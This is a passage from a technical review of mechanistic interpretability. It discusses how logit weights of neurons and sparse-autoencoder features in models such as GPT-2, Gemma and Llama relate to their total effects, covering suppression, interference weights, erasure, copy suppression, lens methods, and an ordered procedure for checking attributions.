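Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, had already found bigram-like predictions in individual neurons. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron outputs exactly zero when it is inactive, which makes it easy to find neurons that respond to only a few tokens. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token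 detectors, all in the first half of its layers. Most responded to variants of one word.

They then multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding and looked at both ends of the resulting list:

| Layer | Tokens that activate the neuron | Tokens it raises most | Tokens it lowers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders" | "title", "titles" |
| 5 | "weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather" |
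| 10 | "school", "schools" | "girl", "boy", "House", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The raised tokens are likely continuations, such as "holder" after "title" and "patterns" after "weather", and the lowered tokens are the ones that activated the neuron. Over 80% of token detectors pointed away from the tokens that activated them, compared with about half if the directions were random. The activating tokens weren't always the ones lowered most.

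Voita and colleagues concluded that the neurons serve to remove information about the current token, and believed this was the first known case of components specialised for removal. A simpler possibility is that the neurons correct the logits. With tied embeddings, the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit, and a vector that cancels this effect also removes some of the information about the token from the residual stream. The output weights alone don't show which purpose the neurons serve, and Voita and colleagues didn't ablate the neurons to see how the predictions changed.

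Later work on suppression has mostly described neurons in late layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports a large family of them that raise or lower the logits of related groups of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single digits. The neurons that lower logits typically come after those that raise them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it studied, and suggests that they might delete earlier features, lower the probability of invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. These late neurons act on a nearly complete prediction, so the findings don't confirm that early neurons in GPT-2 lower the logit of the token that activates them.

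The closest evidence from GPT-2 small is indirect. *Copy Suppression* found that deleting the token embedding just after the layer-0 MLP slightly improves the model's predictions. The embedding's push towards repeating the current token may so do some harm by that point, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2's own neurons remove any of that push.

### Which tokens do features point to at each depth?

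Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used SAEs trained on the residual stream and calculated two lists of token scores for each feature, without running the model on any text:

input scores = W_E × encoder direction

output scores = W_U × final normalisation(decoder direction)

The input scores estimate which tokens activate a feature. The output scores are the feature's logit weights, computed after normalising its decoder direction by itself. This gives a single feature the scale of a whole residual stream vector, so the output scores don't measure how much the feature contributes on real text.

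Liu and Deng wanted to count features whose top tokens belong together. They considered 23 measures and chose three that overlapped only moderately:

- **Spelling similarity.** For each pair among the top ten tokens, take 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer token), then average over all pairs. "Trust" and "trust" differ by one letter out of five, so they score 0.8. "Freezer" and "ice" score only 0.14, although their meanings are related.
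- **Embedding similarity.** Average the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- **Entropy of the top 100 scores.** Apply softmax to the 100 highest scores and calculate −Σ p log p. This is near 0 if one token dominates, and 4.61 if all 100 are equal.

A feature counts as coherent if its two similarities are high enough and its entropy is low enough. None of these measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng took each measure's median in one layer of a model and used it as the cut-off for every layer of that model. They chose the layer about two thirds of the way through each model for output scores and an early layer for input scores.

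In Llama, almost no early features had coherent output tokens, but the share rose steadily with depth, to over 50% in the last layer. By input score, many features in the first few layers were coherent, but almost none were after the first third of the model. Early Llama features therefore mostly respond to input tokens, while late ones predict output tokens.

Both Gemma models had a U-shaped pattern instead. Many early features had coherent output tokens, fewer middle-layer features did, and the share rose again towards the end. The average across all layers was 24% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one. Input scores followed a similar pattern.

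The pattern across layers is more reliable than the percentages. Moving the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the chosen layer reduced Gemma-2-9B's average from 50.5% to 10%, but the layers stayed in nearly the same order. The percentages also cannot be compared between models, because the cut-offs differ. For output scores, the highest entropy allowed was 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.91 in Llama, equivalent to an even spread over about 2 and 18 tokens. For input scores, the cut-offs were within 0.01 of the maximum possible entropy, so that test required almost no concentration on particular tokens.

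The classification broadly matched the judgments of a language model that was given only each feature's top five tokens and asked whether they shared a meaning. The model's agreement with the three measures, corrected for chance, averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect. This comparison excluded borderline cases, using only features that passed all three tests or failed all three.

### Does Gemma's early peak reflect prediction?

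Gemma ties its embedding and unembedding matrices and Llama doesn't, which may explain the difference. In Gemma, an early feature that records "trust" by writing along that token's embedding would have "trust" and "Trust" at the top of its output list, so it could pass all three tests without predicting anything. An equivalent feature in Llama could record the token without pointing towards any coherent group of output tokens, because the unembedding is a separate matrix. The similar shapes of Gemma's input and output curves are consistent with this explanation.

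Some early Gemma features may still predict tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.8, but it falls to about 0.55 in early layers. Many early features therefore write something noticeably different from what they read, and part of the difference could point towards likely next tokens. Tied embeddings are the more likely explanation for the peak, but comparing two model families can't establish this, because Gemma and Llama also differ in other ways, including the sizes of their SAEs.

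Comparing the tokens that activate each feature with its top output tokens would be more informative. If an early feature is active on "weather" and its top output tokens are "weather" and "Weather", it is probably storing the current token. If they are "patterns" and "conditions", it is probably predicting the next one. Liu and Deng counted coherent features on the input and output sides separately, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

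The residual stream can still store the current token when neurons lower it, because the stream includes the original embedding. An SAE on the residual stream describes this whole vector, while a neuron's output vector describes only what the neuron adds. Suppose the embedding contributes 3 along the direction for "weather" and an MLP neuron adds −1. The stream still contains 2, so a residual stream feature may raise "weather" while a transcoder feature for the same MLP lowers it. An analyst should therefore calculate the sign of each feature's effect instead of assuming it from the feature's label. This includes L0M.88, the "M" feature in the WebM trace, which comes from a transcoder.

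Liu and Deng didn't test GPT-2. Like Gemma, GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so Gemma is the better guide to how it would behave. An early peak in GPT-2 would therefore be unsurprising, but the Gemma results don't establish how large it would be or what would cause it.

### What happens when coherent features are removed

Liu and Deng also tested whether these features affect predictions on real text. In each of 16 layers, they sampled 100 features with coherent output tokens. For each one, they took the text where it was most active, cut the text off at that point and set the feature to zero. They measured how much this changed the logit of the feature's top output token. They then did the same with a comparison feature that was active at the same position but had failed all three tests. Some of the results were:

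| Layer | Median logit change, coherent feature | Median change, comparison feature | Pairs where the coherent feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Median effects were 0.8–7.1 for coherent features and 0.02–0.13 for comparison features. This is good evidence that the output list is related to something the model does.

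The test measures a feature's total effect, because every later layer could respond to the change, so it is weaker evidence about direct contributions. At layer 5 of Gemma, most of the 1.36 could have come from later layers that read the feature. Liu and Deng report the size of the change without its sign, so a feature that indirectly lowers its top token would also count as a success. The Llama tests began at layer 16, so they don't cover that model's early features.

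The comparison also favours the coherent features. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two decoder directions to within 5%, but not the activations that multiply them. Each coherent feature was at its strongest, while its partner only had to be active, so the vector removed for the partner may have been much smaller. They also measured the logit of the coherent feature's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the partner to affect. A fairer control would remove a vector of the same total length.

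Another experiment by Liu and Deng suggests that some early features direct attention rather than predict tokens. They split attention scores into feature pairs, as in the WebM trace, but left out the activations and compared every feature with every other in the next layer's heads. They then applied softmax to each feature's scores and called the feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, over 95% of its attention went to ten features. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B qualified, compared with 10% in Llama. Removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention about 100 times as much as removing a comparison feature. In Gemma, the effect was largest at layer 5, the earliest layer tested.

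In the middle and late layers of Llama, features with coherent output tokens tended to have lower attention scores than other features. In its early layers, features that recognise tokens could have higher scores than the rest. This fits the WebM trace, where features for "Web" mattered because L5H1 used them to find the right position. But the calculation scores each feature against the whole dictionary instead of the features active in one text, and it covers only the next layer, while L5H1 read features written several layers earlier.

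### Large weights that serve no purpose

Even a correctly calculated logit weight may have no useful function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic in which they could examine this exactly. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream 256 numbers wide. It has no layer normalisation, so every direct contribution is a fixed product of matrices, with no scale to freeze. Its parameter count also implies that the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, which rules out side effects from tying them.

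When the text reaches "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none of them gives "E" its highest score. The direct path, which combines the token with its position, favours "Mrs". Attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" wins because it scores fairly well on all three. These invented contributions show how this can happen:

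| Path | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

An analyst who looked only at the top token for each path would miss the correct answer three times.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" alone raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute this to interference. The model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a change that helps one pair of tokens also affects unrelated pairs. They define an interference weight as a connection between interpretable parts that is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

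To identify these weights, they used two measurements. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the output probabilities, whether or not the change is an improvement. For a weight w that adds s w to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

Here s is the activation of the token or feature at the other end of the connection, and p_j is the probability that the model gives token j. If s is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, which is about 130 times as large.

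Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive if the weight improves predictions. In the second example, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't, so the weight is helpful if the token is correct more than 21% of the time. "Utions" is never correct after "IN", so its weight can only increase the loss. The increase is small because other paths keep the probability of "utions" tiny. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

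Large weights are sometimes helpful. One feature, active on Chinese text, most strongly raises the logits of Chinese punctuation and the pieces the model builds Chinese characters from. But another responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, and its largest weights are for Arabic script. A third is active on line breaks and predicts more line breaks and spaces. This isn't a side effect of storing the current token, because the model doesn't tie its embeddings, and repeating the current token is sometimes a sensible prediction.

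Turner and colleagues then measured how removing weights affects the model's loss. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, plus an error term to keep the output exact, and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features, attention and logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which they round to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

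The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Effectiveness is therefore a good way to find the important connections, but it doesn't remove all the interference.

Removing 85% of the weights also doesn't produce a simple model, because about 50 million remain, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights had positive average helpfulness, though most contributed very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. They think a better set of features is more likely to simplify the model than a better way of ranking weights.

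The same problem probably affects GPT-2 small, which has to fit 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions. Its early features also have to supply information to 11 later layers, so some of their logit weights may be side effects of that job. Turner and colleagues didn't test this. However, their formula extends easily to a feature's whole direct contribution if the analyst holds the final scale σ at its real value on each text:

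effectiveness = ½ × average of (f / σ)² Var_p(ℓ)

Var_p(ℓ) is the variance of the feature's logit weights, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change this variance, so the analyst doesn't need to subtract the vocabulary mean first. Suppose f / σ is 0.25, and the feature has a logit weight of 4 for one token and 0 for all others. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the feature's effectiveness on that text is 0.125 nats. If the probability is 0.01, the effectiveness is 0.005 nats, even though the feature's list of top tokens is the same.

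## When direct contributions mislead, and how to check them

A feature's direct contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it, because later layers may write something different once the feature is gone. Apart from a small change in the scale σ,

total effect = direct contribution + change in what later layers contribute

Here the total effect is the normal logit minus the logit after removing the feature, so a positive number means the feature supports the token. The last term can cancel the direct contribution or be many times larger.

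### Later layers can erase what an early layer wrote

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components cancel earlier vectors to free up space in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a stream 512 numbers wide. They measured how much of a vector b is still present in the stream a:

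projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and a later head writes (−1.8, 0.5), the stream contains (0.2, 0.5) and the ratio is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, which means a tenth of the first vector is left.

In 300 texts, the output of head L0H2 stayed almost fully present through the first two layers, but its projection ratio was only 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of L0H2's output. To test whether this removal depended on L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads use to form their values. The projection ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output being present in those vectors.

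This erasure has a large effect on attribution. At each position in 30 texts, Janiak and colleagues calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between the model's top two logits, and how much the erasing heads contributed in response. For every unit L0H2 seemed to add to the difference, the erasing heads removed about 0.6 on average.

The researchers then wrote prompts that would make L0H2 look important. Its output happens to point towards the token "bottom", so they used "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07, and direct attribution credited L0H2 with part of that preference. But when they recomputed L0H2's output from 300 unrelated texts, its contribution hardly changed. The same test greatly changed the contributions of the heads that had seemed most important for each prompt. L0H2 therefore supports "bottom" whether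 or not the text mentions a cupboard, and later heads remove most of that support.

A direct contribution that stays the same when the text changes may be misleading. Researchers can check for this by calculating the contribution on unrelated texts, subtracting the average, and following the projection ratio through the layers. Janiak and colleagues also recommend using prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push towards one token then tends to cancel out. Their evidence comes from one head in a small model, so it doesn't establish how common erasure is.

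GPT-2 small's features show signs of something similar. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* describes an experiment that removed the features at each layer one at a time and recorded how the next layer's features changed. The text was "Copyright (C", after which the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 82%. The strongest effects formed chains of features running through several layers. Some chains concerned brackets, others concerned words beginning with C, and another concerned acronyms. Two features in the last layer were pushed strongly upwards by one chain and strongly downwards by another. An analyst who examined only the first chain would overestimate how much of its effect survives.

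### A feature can act mainly through later components

The "M" feature in the WebM text matters because L5H1 copies the information the feature supplies. Features like this can have large effects even if their logit weights look meaningless. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a language model to label its features and warns it that logit effects can be noisy, especially in earlier layers.

Knowing what activates an early feature isn't enough to tell how it affects the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) used an automated agent to explain features by both their inputs and their outputs. The agent's explanations of layer-0 features identified activating inputs most reliably, scoring 0.96. But before the agent revised them, these explanations scored 0.23 on output effects, compared with 0.47 at layer 24.

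Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured how this changes with depth. They chose features whose decoder directions point towards one token's embedding, subtracted each feature from the stream wherever it was active, and let the later layers respond. For Gemma-2-2B, with Google's SAEs, the results were:

| Layers containing the feature | Average change in the token's logit | Total disruption to later layers |
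|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.020 | 29,000 |
| Last quarter | −0.262 | 4,000 |

The disruption figure adds up changes in what the logit lens shows at later layers, so early features score higher partly because more layers follow them. Even so, early features with almost no effect on their own token's logit clearly affected the rest of the model. Cho and colleagues tested only one layer of GPT-2 small, so they couldn't measure the same trend across layers in that model.

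A tidy list of logit weights can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, 89% of the features that respond to a single token have that token at the top of their logit weights, compared with 12% of other features. Tied embeddings probably explain most of these lists, as with Gemma's early features.

The sign of this failure is that a feature has a small direct contribution but a large effect on later features or on logits at other positions. An analyst should therefore remove the feature and measure the logits at every later position. For the "M" feature, the second "Web" is the position to check.

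### Later heads can oppose or replace a prediction

Copy suppression is a more specific kind of cancellation. In GPT-2 small, head L10H7 carries it out in three steps:

1. Earlier components raise the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 forms its query from this prediction, so it attends to the earlier copy of the token.
3. Its OV circuit lowers that token's logit.

*Copy Suppression* attributes about 77% of L10H7's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism, which makes the model less overconfident when it copies. The mechanism is especially likely to affect induction, because the token that induction predicts must already be in the text.

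Suppose a feature directly adds 0.9 to B's logit, and this makes L10H7 put an extra 0.1 of its attention on the earlier B. At full attention L10H7 would lower B's logit by 6, so the extra attention lowers it by 0.6. Removing the feature also removes this 0.6 reduction, so the logit falls by 0.3 in total rather than 0.9.

In self-repair, later components make up for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later one often compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less after the ablation. *Copy Suppression* estimates that the mechanism it describes accounts for 39% of self-repair in the indirect-object task.

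Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. Changes in the final normalisation scale caused part of it. The repair was usually incomplete, though later components sometimes overcorrected. It also varied greatly between texts, so a correction factor measured on one text can't be applied to another.

When an SAE feature is removed, information about its token that remains elsewhere in the stream can look like self-repair. Cho and colleagues removed features and checked whether each feature's token stayed within twice its previous rank according to the logit lens. It did for 96–98% of features in two 8-billion-parameter models, 62–71% in the Gemma-2 models and 27% at the one GPT-2 layer they tested. They call this recovery, but they measured it in the layer where they removed the feature, before any later layer could respond, so it shows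 how much information about the token remained. The results also depended on how the SAE was trained, so a weak effect may mean only that the dictionary stores the same information in several features.

If removing a feature has a total effect much smaller than its direct contribution, and the outputs of a few late heads change, this suggests that those heads are responding to the removal. One can test this by freezing their attention weights at their normal values and removing the feature again. If the total effect moves back towards the direct contribution, changes in where the heads attend caused at least part of the gap.

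### Early layers encode information differently

The logit lens reads an early vector as if it already used the same directions as the final layer. In GPT-2 small, the first layer changes these directions sharply. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the stream at successive layers and found that 87% of the layer-0 features had no close match at layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2.

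This makes the direct contribution poor evidence of what the feature represents, although the contribution itself is still correct, because the unembedding acts on the feature's original vector. Two methods are meant to translate early vectors before reading them.

The tuned lens, developed by Nora Belrose and colleagues, learns a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer l. It trains them on many texts so that the converted stream comes close to the model's final result:

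tuned lens logits = W_U LN(A_l x + b_l)

The J-lens, introduced by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in 2026, uses the model's own derivatives. Its matrix J_l describes how a small change in the stream at layer l typically changes the final stream:

J-lens logits = W_U LN(J_l x)

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Both new methods use an average conversion for each layer, so they can give wrong results for a particular text.

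An independent test on GPT-2 didn't reproduce the J-lens's advantage. It used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model finally predicted. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, where it should have had an advantage.

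The first fit used only 30 texts, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, but increasing the number to 150 changed little. Other adjustments improved the J-lens's early rankings by a factor of up to 20 but didn't put it ahead. Its code passed two basic checks, one of which was that it gave exactly the same results as the logit lens when J_l was the identity.

When the test kept only the largest 1% of J_l's entries, the J-lens won the comparison at seven of the 11 layers, but it was ranking common tokens highly regardless of the text. Across all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The entries the test kept came from two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2's stream is known to have extremely large values.

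The logit lens also favours common tokens, because the final normalisation's offset adds a constant to each token's logit that tends to be larger for common tokens (its correlation with log frequency is 0.66). Removing this constant worsened the right token's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A good rank at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed the answer by that layer.

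This test covers only two small models, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The results give analysts a reason not to rely on the J-lens for GPT-2, but they don't show that the J-lens fails on larger models. Analysts using any lens should count how many different tokens it produces and compare it with a baseline that always predicts common tokens.

### Adding indirect effects to a feature's logit weights

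Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, adjusted the logit weights of individual features to include the responses of later layers. For a feature in layer l with decoder direction d, leaving out normalisation, the new weights are

W_U [Π_{k>l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)] d

J_A^k and J_M^k are the derivatives of layer k's attention and MLP outputs, calculated on a reference text. I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of the stream that passes through a layer unchanged. Keeping only the identity terms gives the ordinary logit weights.

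An example with single numbers shows what the product adds. Suppose one later component responds to a feature by writing −0.5 times its value, and the next writes 0.2 times whatever it receives. The product is

(1 + 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6

The four terms are the direct path, the path through each component alone, and the path through both. If the direct contribution is 0.9, the estimated total effect is 0.54.

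To test the new weights, Lee and colleagues set features to high activations after neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the rankings, then counted how many of them each method had among its own top 25. For 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 small, the averages were:

| Method | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Query Lens | 15.2% |
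| Ordinary logit weights | 12.6% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% |
| Effect of removing the feature at its natural activation | 5.7% |

Query Lens therefore found about 3.8 of the 25 tokens, and the ordinary weights about 3.1. Query Lens had a larger relative advantage in early layers, where indirect effects matter more, but both methods were less accurate there. Lee and colleagues say the tuned lens did poorly because it was trained on whole stream vectors, which differ in length and structure from a single feature's direction.

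The low score for removal shows how much the result depends on the intervention. Removing a feature where it naturally occurs affects different tokens than amplifying it after an unrelated opening. The 15.2% measures success at predicting the effects of amplification, which is not what an analyst explaining a real prediction is trying to find out.

Query Lens improved more on the input side, where it works backwards from the encoder direction to find the tokens that activate a feature. Its top 25 tokens included 39% of the tokens that most strongly activated GPT-2 small's features, compared with 8% for the encoder direction without later adjustments. But the formulas, as written, follow changes at a single position, so for induction they leave out the path by which L5H1 carries information from the first "M" to the second "Web".

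Lee and colleagues also suggest that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a matrix that predicts the later layer's response from the earlier feature. Matrices for the same later layer had similar column spaces. But the column space contains the directions the later layer writes, and the directions it reads are in the row space, so this result alone is weak support for their idea.

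### How much one feature's effect varies with the text

A feature's direct contribution always points in the same direction, but its total effect doesn't have to. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how consistent total effects are by removing features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 texts each. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the resulting logit changes:

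consistency = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) over all pairs of texts i and k

A feature that acted only through the direct path would score almost exactly 1. If a feature changed the logits in one direction in two texts and in a perpendicular direction in two others, it would score 0.33.

One of their tasks was close to induction. The model saw a list of random words in which a short sequence appeared twice, and had to copy the word that had followed it the first time. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active in at least 90% of the examples, then removed them together:

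| Type of SAE | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without similar random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Top-k | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matryoshka batch top-k | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8% |

The model normally got all the examples right. The chosen features clearly mattered for copying in the last two SAEs, but none of the 14 features had a consistent effect on the logits. The researchers selected 239 features across this task and three others that depend on the prompt. They could classify the effects of only 80, of which 74 were diffuse and three had a single direction.

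Part of this result follows from how the features were selected. They had to be active whichever word comes next, and such a feature can't help by always promoting the same word. The "board" feature in GELU-2L would have failed this test, because it is active only when "board" is the word to copy. The study therefore shows that some features support copying without promoting any particular token, not that all induction features work this way.

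Direct effects on the logits can still contain some information about total effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the decoder directions of 300 features to the residual stream in each of four models and counted how many later features changed. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor of this count was the overall size of the feature's logit weights, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In GPT-2 small, the crowding of other decoder directions around the feature's own direction predicted the count better, with a correlation of 0.47.

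Duan also tried using direct-logit statistics alone to pick out, in advance, features with consistent effects and limited side effects. In Pythia-70M, the chosen features had more consistent effects than the rejected ones (0.86 against 0.81), but their side effects were not significantly lower. In Llama, neither measure improved significantly. These statistics could help an analyst choose which features to examine first, but they can't replace an intervention.

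Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured total effects across the whole vocabulary in 2024. They removed features from an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and measured the changes in the logits at that token and the following ones. By their measure, the effect was about as concentrated as an equal change to 10–14% of the logits, compared with 60% for removing a single dimension of the stream. The features' effects were sparser, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens.

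### An ordered check

The following steps separate the direct contribution from everything else that a feature does:

1. **Calculate the direct term.** Use the feature's real activation and the final σ, and subtract the vocabulary mean. Repeat the calculation on unrelated texts where the feature is active, to see whether the result depends on the text.
2. **Remove the feature from the direct path only.** Run the model normally, subtract f d from the final stream, and apply the final normalisation and unembedding again. Every later layer keeps its normal output, so any difference from step 1 comes from the change in σ.
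3. **Remove it with later layers free to respond.** Subtract f d in the layer that wrote it and recompute everything afterwards. Measure the logits at this position and all later ones, and save each later component's direct contribution before and after.
4. **Compare with matched random features.** Choose features from the same dictionary that are active at the same position and write vectors of similar length. Put at least 50 of them through steps 1 to 3, measuring the same token.
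5. **Repeat on ordinary text.** Use texts where the feature is active, and include weak activations as well as strong ones.

Subtracting only f d in step 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the stream. If the analyst replaces the whole vector with an SAE reconstruction, the comparison run must also use the full reconstruction, as Hoang and colleagues did. Otherwise the measured effect includes the reconstruction error.

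The GPT-2 chains described earlier show why step 4 matters. In a sentence about Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, removing the bracket chain reduced the probability of a closing bracket from 42.2% to almost zero. Removing a control chain in the same layers reduced it by only 3 percentage points. In a sentence ending in "C", removing a chain for words beginning with C reduced the probability of "NET" from 14.9% to almost zero, but so did removing the control. Only the bracket result is therefore evidence of a specific effect. The controls were also rough, because they used feature 0 in every layer without matching its activation.

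The same experiment shows why step 5 specifies texts where the feature is active. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* reports that averaging the effects over hundreds of random snippets of web text produced only noise.

### A worked case

Suppose a feature directly contributes +0.9 to a token's logit. Removing it from the direct path lowers the logit by 0.88, so the change in σ hardly matters. Removing it and recomputing the later layers lowers the logit by only 0.1. The feature's direct contribution multiplies the token's odds by about 2.5, but its total effect multiplies them by only 1.1.

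Later layers must account for the difference of about 0.8, but they could do so in two ways. The direct contributions saved in step 3 distinguish them (this table ignores the change in σ):

| Contribution to the logit | Erasure, normal run | Erasure, feature removed | Backup, normal run | Backup, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Later head | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
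| Sum | +0.1 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

The total effect is 0.1 with both erasure and backup. With erasure, the later head cancels the feature in the normal run, so the feature never provides much support. With backup, the feature provides the support, but another head provides it instead when the feature is missing.

Suppose that 100 matched features have direct contributions to the same token mostly between −0.1 and +0.1, and total effects mostly between −0.3 and +0.3. The feature's direct contribution is clearly unusual, but its total effect is not. The analyst can conclude that the feature writes strongly towards the token and that this prediction barely depends on it. The feature may still affect other tokens, later positions or other texts, so the result doesn't show that it is useless.

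Running the model on ordinary text can narrow down the cause. Suppose the total effect stays near +0.1 when the token has already appeared but rises to about +0.7 when it hasn't, while the direct contribution stays the same. Copy suppression would then be the likely explanation, because L10H7 can suppress only a token it can attend to. The analyst can test this by freezing L10H7's attention weights and repeating step 3.
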